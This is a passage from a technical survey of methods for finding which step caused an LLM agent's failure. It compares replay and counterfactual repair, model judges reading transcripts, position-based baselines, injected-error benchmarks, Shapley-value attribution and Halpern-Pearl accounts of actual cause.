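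*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to improve the diagnosis. The system picks a step that may have caused the failure, writes a correction for the suspected error, and reruns the agent from that step. It then revises its diagnosis based on whether the answer changed from wrong to right. On four sets of multi-step problems, it located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same diagnosing model. The gains were largest on records of structured tool use.

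According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *REFLECT* corrects a run by adding a repair message to the recorded conversation. Lin and colleagues also tested a placebo and repairs at the wrong step. The wrong-step control is useful because a message that works equally well anywhere in the run is probably helping the agent with the answer rather than correcting a particular mistake.

Some failures don't begin at any particular step. *Before the Fall* compares how often an agent fails when replayed from a given point with how often it fails when replayed from the start. If it nearly always fails from the start, the task may be too hard for it. Of the study's 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely, 5 were failures from the start, and 7 gave unstable results.

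### Is the restored run the same run?

To replay a run, you have to return the agent to the situation it was in. You can save a snapshot of the files, databases and conversation and load it later, or start from the beginning and repeat every recorded action. Canale and Soulis used the second method and required every tool result to match the original exactly before they changed anything.

Snapshots can omit something that affects how a run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed script chose the actions, so any difference had to come from the environment. Although the snapshots were identical to the saved states, 9 of the 24 continuations differed when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20%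 of the time.

The missing item was the program's position in a sequence of random numbers. Programs usually take "random" numbers from a sequence determined by a starting value called a seed. If the original run had used 40 numbers, its next tool call would use the 41st, but the restored copy would start again from the first. A tool that worked in the original run might therefore fail in the copy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, all 24 continuations matched. Repeating the recorded actions also worked, because the program then used the same random numbers along the way.

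Comparing the five copies restored from the same snapshot with one another would have missed the error, because they all started from the same wrong position and always agreed. Only comparing them with the original run, or with a run rebuilt from its recorded actions, revealed the error.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that the number of faithful replays depends on what one compares. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the recorded text, database changes and final verdict. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. But when they ignored differences in the text, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4. Most of the mismatches were in the expiry times of login credentials.

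Such differences don't matter for checking whether the same code has the same effect, but they may matter in a replay with a live agent, because the agent reads the text and could react to it.

A restored run can pass all these checks and still behave differently later. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, the original run had logged in 20 times, and its log contained only one login token. One restored version also used a single token, while the other received a new one at each login. Both passed every check, so Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out and then tried to write to a playlist with the first token. The write succeeded in the version with many tokens but failed in the single-token version, where logging out had canceled the token.

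The outside world can also change between a run and its replay. In one of the runs that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia had originally answered a request but refused the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests.

### A proposed standard of evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should not blame something in an agent's history just because it appears in the record of a failed run. They should restore the run, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change:

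| Change to the history | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors in it | Change "17 days" to "27 days" | Did the earlier error affect the answer? |
| Attribute the same words to another source | Present "17 days have passed" as a tool's result instead of the agent's own note | Does the agent trust its own statements too much? |
| Substitute harmless text of the same length | Replace earlier messages with routine ones | Was the content to blame, or the length? |
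| Insert an error | Add an outdated 30-day limit to a sound history | Is this kind of error enough to cause the failure? |

Earlier experiments suggest that such changes can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which models corrected a false statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when the same words appeared as their own thought. In another study, models played 80 rounds of a cooperation game. Replacing the records of 78 rounds with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%.

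The proposed standard also requires a "replay certificate", a measurement of how closely restored runs match the original when nothing has been changed. Researchers would decide in advance how close the match must be. If their claim depends on an exact sequence of events, the restored run should repeat that sequence. If it concerns success rates, the restored and original conditions should lead to similar rates over many continuations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they discuss, including *Causal Agent Replay* and *REFLECT*. They would also accept a method of diagnosis that uses fewer resources, if researchers had validated it on failures whose causes replay had confirmed.

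### When is the standard too demanding?

One objection to replaying runs is that it takes a lot of computation. Testing every step of a 60-step run, with five continuations after a correction and five after the original action, takes 600 continuations. Each covers about half the run on average, so diagnosing one failure would take as much computation as 300 full runs. Testing only the three most suspicious steps would reduce this to 30 continuations, but the real cause might not be among them. Showing that success rates match closely also takes many continuations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that a margin of 5 percentage points would require about 1,500 independent pairs of continuations in an experiment they have designed but not run.

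Exact repetition may also be impossible when another company runs the model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original, while all 34 matched on a system they controlled. Four comparisons are very few, but Shah explains why a hosted model can vary even at its least random setting. The provider processes many users' requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. With such a model, researchers have to compare success rates.

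Other actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be repeated safely. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason, but then the result also depends on how closely those tools resemble the real ones.

It also isn't clear how often an imperfect restoration leads to a wrong diagnosis. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final grade never changed, even when the sequence of tool failures did. This was partly because their script kept retrying failed calls until they worked. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have reached a different answer.

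If the corrected and placebo runs start from the same restored state, comparing them fairly tests whether the correction helps in that state, even if that state differs slightly from the original one. That may be enough to decide whether to adopt a fix. But to claim that a particular step made the original run fail, a developer also has to show that the restored state matches the original in every way that could affect the result.

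## Can a model find the failing step by reading the transcript?

Replaying a run is expensive and sometimes impossible, so developers often read the transcript of a failed run, or have a language model read it, and name the step or type of error that seems responsible. In one recent test, the best models picked the step that human annotators had marked in about half of short runs and 40% of long ones. But a model can match some of the marked steps just by picking positions where they tend to fall in a run, and reading alone can't prove that a suspicious step caused the failure.

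### Naming the type of error

To name the type of error, a reader needs a list of types, called a taxonomy. Huo and colleagues mention one called MAST, which describes 14 kinds of failure from more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, list 16 types of error in RAG systems and group them by the part of the system that caused them:

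| Stage | What it does | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Splits documents into passages | 3 | A passage about typhoons says "the country", and only another passage names the Philippines |
| Retrieval | Finds passages that resemble the question | 3 | The question is about two companies, but every passage is about one of them |
| Reranking | Reorders the passages and drops the lowest | 2 | The passage with one defendant's sentence falls below the cutoff |
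| Generation | Writes the answer | 8 | The model adds two amounts that don't belong together |

Most errors in the first three stages are retrieval failures because they keep information from the model. The generation stage includes both comprehension and reasoning failures.

Leung and colleagues labeled 377 wrong answers from their own system by hand, recording the earliest stage that went wrong, as Newman did in her mathematics interviews. They then built an automatic classifier. It attributes the error to generation if more than half of the necessary passages reached the model that wrote the answer, and otherwise works back through the earlier stages. The classifier matched the human labels on the stage for 57.8% of the answers and on the type of error for 40.3%.

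Some of this agreement is luck. If the classifier had assigned its stage labels at random, keeping the same number of each, it would have matched the human labels about 28% of the time. A measure called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

κ = (0.578 − 0.283) / (1 − 0.283) ≈ 0.41

Merging the other three stages, so that the classifier only has to tell generation errors from the rest, raises agreement to 76%. But chance agreement also rises, to 59%, so kappa is still 0.41. The main problem is that the classifier blamed generation for 40 of the 161 errors that people had blamed on retrieval. Its rule may be partly responsible, because a model can receive more than half of the necessary passages and still lack the one with the answer.

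Leung and colleagues had the classifier name the type of error ten times for each of 832 wrong answers. For 85% of them, it gave the same type at least seven times. But it was less accurate than it was consistent, so a repeated diagnosis is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

These figures compare a program with human labels, so they don't show how often two people would agree. *Verifying the Verifiers* measured agreement between people on failures in a software engineering test and found a kappa of 0.929. The best model judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833 against the human labels. The judges had to tell agent failures from defects in the task itself, and running the tests can help with that. People agree less when the categories depend on what an agent noticed or intended. Kraishan's kappa, for example, was 0.47. Even when agreement is high, a label can be wrong,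 because two people can both blame the same conspicuous but harmless step.

### Naming the step

Developers usually look for the failing step by giving a model the whole transcript, or by showing it one step at a time and asking whether the mistake has occurred yet. If the transcript is very long, the model can search it instead. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes model judges that use read-only tools to open only the parts they need.

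Researchers often test these methods on Who&When, the 2025 set of 184 failed runs also used to test FAMAS and AgenTracer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the best results from the original study. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models:

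| Model | Right step in short, generated runs | Right step in long, hand-built runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the 2025 study | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

Differences among the newer models may be due to luck. The percentages match a test on 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of the long runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7. With so few runs, Opus 4.8's true accuracy on long runs could be from about 24% to 58%.

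Models are better at naming the agent responsible than at naming the exact step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long runs. That could help a developer decide which agent's instructions to examine, though the agent may have acted many times during the run.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models contain more information about the faulty step than they give in their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize faulty steps from a model's internal activity as the model processed the transcript. When asked directly, Qwen 2.5 7B found the faulty step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, while the probe found it in 47.6%.

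Zheng and colleagues conclude that models can encode which step failed without naming it. But the probe learned from labeled examples, while the model had only a prompt. If the labeled steps tend to come at similar places in the runs, the probe could have learned those positions as well as what a mistake looks like. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only each step's position would show how much this matters.

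### A rule that doesn't read the run

Naagarajan and Streif studied how far a step's position alone can explain a high score. They collected failed runs from τ-bench, which tests an agent on requests from simulated airline and shop customers. On three groups of runs, always naming the last step as the failing one matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o read the runs and did worse on all three groups.

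The rule does well because Naagarajan and Streif define the decisive step as the first action that makes success impossible. At each point in a failed run, they check whether taking the correct actions from there would still leave the database in the right state. If the agent cancels a reservation it should have changed, and the correct actions can't restore it, the cancellation is decisive.

But most of the agents failed by stopping too soon. In one run, the agent looked up an airline customer's details, then transferred them to a human without making the change they had requested. The change was still possible at the end, so no action had ruled out success. In such cases, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up as the failing step, which is usually the last step.

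In their larger collection, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. They also tested the fixed rules on 38 failures with a confirmed step. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time, close to the 42.5% expected from choosing at random, which was this high because many of the runs were very short. The rule's true accuracy could be between 29% and 60%, so it lost most of its advantage but may have kept some.

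The share varies too much across agents and tasks for 11% to be typical. It was 36% for airline requests and 2% for shop requests. For GPT-4.1 on a newer version of the test, it was 63% for shop requests and 87% for telephone and internet support. For a programming agent, it was either 7.6% or 52.4%, depending on how Naagarajan and Streif checked whether the correct repair was still possible.

A failure without a decisive step in this sense may still have a step worth correcting. The run might well have succeeded if the airline agent had changed the reservation instead of transferring the customer. Some of the other 89% may therefore also have a decisive step by the usual definition.

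The choice of definition also explains much of the judges' poor performance. In airline runs of at least six steps, GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently because it was looking for an early cause. Naagarajan and Streif then told another model, Mistral Small 24B, that when an agent just stops, the decisive step is the one where it gives up. The model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one group of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Always naming the last step was still more accurate.

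### Subtracting what position explains

Naagarajan and Streif propose a corrected score:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed rule

Each fixed rule uses the same guess for every run, either the first, middle or last step. To avoid favoring a rule that happens to fit one set of runs, researchers can choose the best rule on half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. For one group of airline runs, a method based on the agent's internal activity was right 53% of the time, 35 points less than the last-step rule's 88%.

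The correction makes less difference on Who&When, where the marked steps are more spread out. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the short runs, and always naming the last is right in 12.1% of the long ones. Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to ten published results. The table gives each method's accuracy, with its gain in percentage points in brackets. Bold marks gains whose 95% interval lies above zero:

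| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | **51.6% (+35.7)** | **27.6% (+15.5)** |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | **42.9% (+27.0)** | 20.7% (+8.6) |
| AgenTracer, without the correct answer | **37.3% (+21.4)** | – |
| CORRECT | **38.1% (+22.2)** | 17.2% (+5.1) |
| CHIEF | – | **29.3% (+17.2)** |
| Best method in the 2025 study | 25.4% (+9.5) | 8.6% (−3.4) |

RAFFLES uses a language model to reason about where the fault is. Zhang and colleagues trained the AgenTracer model on replayed and injected errors. CORRECT looks up patterns from earlier errors, and CHIEF uses a model to work out how the steps depend on one another.

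A better fixed rule is to always name the second step, which is right in 26.0% of the short runs, slightly more often than the best method in the 2025 study. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT are still much more accurate than this rule, as are the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which were right 43% to 52% of the time.

A method that clearly beats these rules must be using what happened in the run. But its score on Who&When still measures agreement with annotators, who may have had several reasonable choices. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of the 143 runs in another collection, TRAIL, contained more than one marked error, with an average of four per run. Choosing one of them as the cause requires judging which mattered most, and people could reasonably disagree.

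### Adding errors to successful runs

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators' judgments by putting an error into a run themselves. In *WHO&WHEN PRO* (July 2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues released 12,326 failed runs made this way. They replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, introduced an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. Each run's label gives the responsible agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error, such as faulty perception, planning or verification.

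The collection is 67 times the size of Who&When and covers 26 existing tests and 15 systems for running agents. With a set this large, researchers can detect differences between diagnostic methods that chance variation would hide on 28 or 58 runs. They can also train a method on some failures and test it on others.

Some of the labels may be wrong, because an agent can fail for an unrelated reason after a harmless error. Suppose researchers add 100 errors, of which 40 cause failure and 60 have no effect. If the agent would have failed 20% of the time anyway, 12 of the harmless errors will also be followed by a failure. A filter that compares one successful run with one failed run would keep all 52 errors, and 12 of them would be wrongly labeled as the cause of the failure. Placebo replays, which leave out the added error, would show how often this happens.

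Injected errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, since they can clash with what the agent wrote earlier. Researchers who tested debugging methods on artificial software faults were misled about which methods work best, so a method that does well on *Who&When Pro* still needs testing on natural failures.

### Reading compared with repairing

*When Failures Propagate* also uses injected errors, to compare reading a transcript with repairing the run. Its test, AgenticRAG-FP, uses questions that take two or three searches to answer, each of which it calls a hop. The researchers changed a fact in the documents from one hop, and the agent continued from the next. They then gave the runs that ended in a wrong answer to four diagnostic methods:

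- The coverage rule checks how much of the correct final answer appears in each hop's documents, and blames the earliest hop where little of it does.
- The model judge reads the transcript and names the earliest hop that went wrong.
- Frozen repair redoes the search at one hop, keeps the documents from all other hops and has the model answer again.
- Regenerated repair redoes the search at one hop and lets the agent carry out all the later hops again.

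Both repair methods start with the first hop and stop as soon as a repair produces the correct answer. The table shows how often each method found the altered hop:

| Method | Altered at hop 1 (91 runs) | Altered at hop 2 (51 runs) | Altered at hop 3 (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Frozen repair | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Regenerated repair | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

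The coverage rule's perfect score at hop 1 is misleading. The first search usually returns documents that help to find the next fact but don't contain the final answer, so the rule flags hop 1 even if nothing went wrong there. In a separate experiment with more visible faults, such as empty or irrelevant results, the rule flagged hop 1 in 96% of all failures.

Regenerated repair has a similar bias. Suppose the altered fact was at hop 2. The method first redoes hop 1, which was fine, and lets the agent continue. The agent searches again at hop 2 and finds the unaltered document, because the researchers changed only the copy in the earlier run. The answer is now correct, so the method wrongly identifies hop 1 as the failing step. Trying every hop and choosing the latest one whose repair works, as Shah does when resampling steps, would probably avoid many of these errors.

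Frozen repair keeps the altered document at hop 2 while it tests hop 1, so it is less likely to make this mistake. But it also keeps the later searches that followed from the altered fact, so correcting hop 2 may not help if the documents from hop 3 are still about the wrong subject.

In one example, the agent had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. It originally found Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. When the researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at hop 2, the agent reported that the documents didn't give the president's name. The coverage rule and regenerated repair placed the error at hop 1, the judge placed it at hop 3, and only frozen repair correctly placed it at hop 2.

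Overall, though, frozen repair was not clearly better than the judge at hop 2. Both were right on 19 of the 51 runs, and both were wrong on 15. Frozen repair alone was right on 11, and the judge alone on 6. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about 33% of the time.

Neither the judge nor frozen repair did well on the harder questions. On those that took two searches, the judge found an error at hop 2 in 15 of 23 runs and frozen repair found it in 19. On those that took three, the judge found it in 10 of 28 runs and frozen repair in 11, while guessing among the three hops would be right in about 9. The agents and judges were GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

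All four methods also use the correct answer to the question. The coverage rule looks for words from the answer, the judge reads it, and the repair methods use it to decide when to stop. A developer testing an agent on questions with known answers would have it too, but a company investigating a customer's complaint often wouldn't, so these results may overstate how well the methods would work on complaints.

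The comparison also lacks a placebo. Some of the 51 runs might have failed even without the altered fact, and those runs would have no correct hop to find.

### The case for reading

Reading the transcript uses fewer tokens than repairing steps. For errors at hop 2, the judge used about 4,000 tokens per correct diagnosis, compared with 5,750 for frozen repair and 29,400 for regenerated repair. These were short runs with at most two repairs each. The difference would be much larger if a developer tested every step of a long run.

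Reading the transcript also works when nobody can recreate the agent's situation, as long as someone saved the transcript. For example, a developer can read how an agent canceled an order last month without rerunning the cancellation.

A fuller record can make the diagnosis easier. For example, a server log could show why the shop's delivery lookup returned an empty list. *CatchBench* (2026) describes TraceElephant, a set of failed runs that lets judges see more of what happened in each one. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested six ways of having GPT-4o read these runs, and even the best found the right step in only 27% to 28% of them. Letting the judge run code can also help, but *Verifying the Verifiers* found that the benefit depends on the model.

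### Causes and symptoms

The main objection to relying on a transcript is that it shows what accompanied the failure but not what caused it. A later step can look worse than the original mistake because the mistake's effects carry over into it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its attempts to recover also went wrong, and a reader who judged each step separately might blame one of those.

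Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to correct for this with a method called SOAP. SOAP gives each step a suspicion score based on a model's internal activity, then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps drew on. It estimates these links from the model's attention, which indicates how much the model used each earlier part of the text. With a model of 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones, without being given the correct answers. The best of the other methods they tried with the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%.

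Attention still doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded if the earlier step had been different. An agent may refer to an earlier error repeatedly and then fail for some other reason.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't even show that the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif had Mistral Small 24B rate how likely each of 660 τ-bench runs was to have failed. It gave 640 the highest possible failure score, including all 64 that had succeeded. This was one fairly small model with one prompt, but any reader would face the same difficulty, because success depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one.

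A missing step is also hard to see. The shop's agent never opened the amendment, but every step in its transcript looks sound. A reader would notice the error only if they already knew about the amendment or searched the shop's site for it.

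## How is blame divided when several stages fail together?

When an agent is weak at retrieval, comprehension and reasoning all at once, the gain from correcting one stage depends on whether the others are already working. Finding the right document and reading it carefully are each of little use without the other, much as the simple view of reading treats reading comprehension as the product of decoding and language comprehension. Two experimenters who replace the same agent's outputs with correct ones, one stage at a time, can therefore blame different stages if they work in a different order.

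### How the order of swaps changes the verdict

Suppose an agent answers 40% of a large set of questions correctly, and experimenters correct its stages in every combination:

| Stages corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Retrieval | 60% |
| Comprehension | 45% |
| Reasoning | 45% |
| Retrieval and comprehension | 80% |
| Retrieval and reasoning | 70% |
| Comprehension and reasoning | 50% |
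| All three | 100% |

One experimenter corrects retrieval first, then comprehension, then reasoning. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and 100%, so each stage gets credit for 20 points. Another works backward. Correcting reasoning adds 5 points, comprehension adds another 5, and retrieval adds the remaining 50. Both have measured correctly, but the first would conclude that the three stages matter equally, and the second that retrieval is nearly the whole problem.

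### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging each stage's contribution over all possible orders. Three stages have six:

| Order of correction | Retrieval | Comprehension | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, comprehension, reasoning | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Retrieval, reasoning, comprehension | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Comprehension, retrieval, reasoning | 35 | 5 | 20 |
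| Comprehension, reasoning, retrieval | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasoning, retrieval, comprehension | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Reasoning, comprehension, retrieval | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| **Average** | **33.3** | **15.8** | **10.8** |

The averages add up to 60 points, the full gain from correcting everything. In symbols, if *v*(*S*) is the accuracy with the set of stages *S* corrected and *n* is the number of stages, the Shapley value of stage *i* is

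φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out stage *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the stages in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what correcting *i* adds once the stages in *S* have been corrected.

The average can mislead a developer because it covers all six orders of repair, and the developer will follow only one. Comprehension's value of 15.8 points is an average of contributions that range from 5 to 30. Improving comprehension alone gains 5 points, while improving it after retrieval has been corrected gains 20. An agent whose stages didn't affect each other could have the same three averages, but improving its comprehension would gain 15.8 points in any order.

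In this example the corrections reinforce each other, since the separate gains of 20, 5 and 5 points add up to only half the joint gain. Improvements can also overlap. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes five changes to a search system that each improved its ranking score when tested alone. If the separate gains had added up, the score would have risen from 0.412 to 0.667, but with all five changes it reached only 0.483, partly because several of the changes did the same job.

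An addition can also have an average effect near zero but still matter in particular combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with every combination of five additions, including tools, reasoning instructions and a prompt to check its own work. On questions that combine several facts, self-checking had a Shapley value, or weighted average effect across combinations, of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in ten repeated tests, adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193. Adding it to an agent that also had reasoning instructions made almost no difference (0.215 without it and 0.220 with it).

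### What it costs to estimate

Each additional stage doubles the number of combinations, so three stages have 8 and five have 32. A run with 20 steps has more than a million, which is too many to test.

*Causal Agent Replay* estimates each step's value by sampling. The method starts with a version of the run in which the agent chooses again at every step. It then puts the original actions back one at a time, in random order, and measures how much each one raises the failure rate. It repeats this for other random orders, pairing each with its reverse to make the estimate more precise, and stops when it reaches a spending limit.

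In one of Shah's artificial test models, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. Rerunning one step while keeping the other's error lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Each step therefore seems responsible for 70 points, 140 in total, but rerunning both lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to 9%. The exact Shapley value is 45.5 points per step, and Shah's estimates were 44 and 45.

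Sampling still requires a lot of computation. For a 20-step run, 100 random orderings with ten continuations at each stage of the rebuilding would take about 21,000 continuations. Some of them would also make little sense. If the agent looks up a different order at step 2, keeping its original refund at step 5 creates a run that the agent would never have produced. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the general problem that an action's contribution depends on the actions it builds on.

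### An early study of blame in a pipeline

Researchers faced this problem before today's agents existed. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what it saw, a language model turned the words into possible captions without seeing the photograph, and a reranker picked the best one. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system, and had people judge the resulting captions for 1,000 photographs:

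| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The full set of corrections and judgments cost $1,850.

The components may affect one another even though their three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, because overlap on some photographs can cancel out reinforcement on others. All three were partly at fault in one case, where the detector gave a low score to a blender that wasn't in the photograph, the language model put the blender in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence anyway.

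Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector's list wrongly included "computer". After people corrected the list, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, produced a caption about a person.

The shop's agent can go wrong in the same way. If it misses the amendment and also miscounts the days as 37, the two errors cancel out and it correctly refuses the return. Correcting only the count makes it compare 27 with 30 and wrongly accept the return. For this one question, the Shapley value of correcting the count is −½ and that of supplying the amendment is +½. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that the stage's original output was right.

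### When either error would have been enough

If an agent misses the amendment and also miscounts the days as 17, it wrongly accepts the return, and correcting only one of the errors doesn't change the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the "but-for" test used in law, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails here because it implies that neither error caused the wrong answer.

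Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest, where either match would burn it down. To count each match as a cause, they let the but-for test take place under changed circumstances. In simplified form, an event is an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event once one fixes certain other facts, possibly at values they didn't really have. Fixing those facts must not prevent the outcome while the event is still present.
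3. The event contains nothing unnecessary. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

The first arsonist's match is a cause of the fire because the fire would have depended on it if the second arsonist had not dropped one. The second match is a cause for the same reason. For the shop's agent, missing the amendment is a cause of the wrong answer because the answer would have depended on that mistake if the count had been right.

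Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, lets other facts be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the two matches together are the cause, and each match is only part of it. This suits debugging, because the developer learns that both errors have to change. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

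Both definitions assume that the same circumstances always produce the same outcome, which is untrue of most agents. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions Beckers's 2025 extension to models that involve chance.

Causes can also differ in degree. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. In a vote won 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a vote won 6–5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

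This measure picks up a difference that the Shapley value misses:

| | Correct neither | Correct one | Correct both | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either error is enough to cause failure | Wrong | Wrong | Right | ½ each | ½ each |
| Failure requires both errors | Wrong | Right | Right | ½ each | 1 each |

The first row describes the agent that missed the amendment and miscounted. The second might describe an agent that miscounts and then skips a check that would have caught the mistake. The Shapley values are identical, but the first agent needs two repairs and the second needs only one.

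### Errors that never take effect

In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is called preemption, because one cause acts before the other can.

Suppose the shop's agent answers from memory without searching while the search tool happens to be down. The outage plays no part in this failure, since the agent never calls the tool. But making the agent search wouldn't help while the tool is down, and repairing the tool wouldn't help if the agent doesn't use it. The swaps therefore give the same results as for overdetermination, and the Shapley value splits the blame equally.

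Halpern and Pearl handle such cases by including intermediate events, such as whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. The agent's trajectory supplies this information, because it contains no failed search. Responsibility is then ½ for the decision not to search and 0 for the outage. The developer still has to fix both to get a right answer.

An early error may also have no effect because a later step repairs it. *MASIF* examined local errors in multi-agent systems and found that the agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A managing agent stepped in for 9.8%, and another agent made up for the error in 1.4%. If the run then fails for a different reason, the repaired error can look like a cause in the transcript, even though correcting it would not have prevented the failure.

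Following a chain of causes backward can be misleading for a similar reason. In another of Halpern and Pearl's stories, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. A second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat him, and that caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment didn't cause him to be alive, because without it Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he would have survived. Similarly, an agent's step 5 may cause step 9, and step 9 may cause the failure, even though step 5 didn't cause the failure.

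A later stage can also hide the benefit of a correction. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) tests an investment program, which contains no language model, in a simulated market. One component estimates the market's state, and a second uses that estimate to generate possible future returns. The first component was often wrong, but replacing its estimate with the true state had no clear effect. The second component preserved only 29% of the real difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so it lost most of the better information. The paper therefore classifies the first component's share of the blame as "unresolved" rather than zero.

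Correcting one error can also reveal another. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) gives the example of a tool call with an invalid argument name. The agent had also chosen the wrong tool, but this becomes clear only after the name is corrected and the call works.

### When bad reasoning spoils the search

All these methods treat the stages as separately correctable, but in an agent each stage feeds the next. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly decides that headphones are accessories, searches for "accessory returns" and never finds the amendment on electronics. Like the search for Himalayan birds, this is a retrieval failure that began with a reasoning error, and supplying the amendment would hide the reasoning error.

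An experimenter can trace the error with narrower swaps. The experimenter first keeps the agent's query but replaces the results with the best that any search engine could return for it. If the amendment is still missing, the query was at fault. The experimenter then corrects the belief behind the query by telling the agent that headphones count as electronics, and lets it search again. If the agent now finds the amendment, the reasoning error caused the retrieval failure. *Dittany* (2026), which repairs multi-agent systems, makes the related point that a failure may show up in one action but need repair elsewhere.

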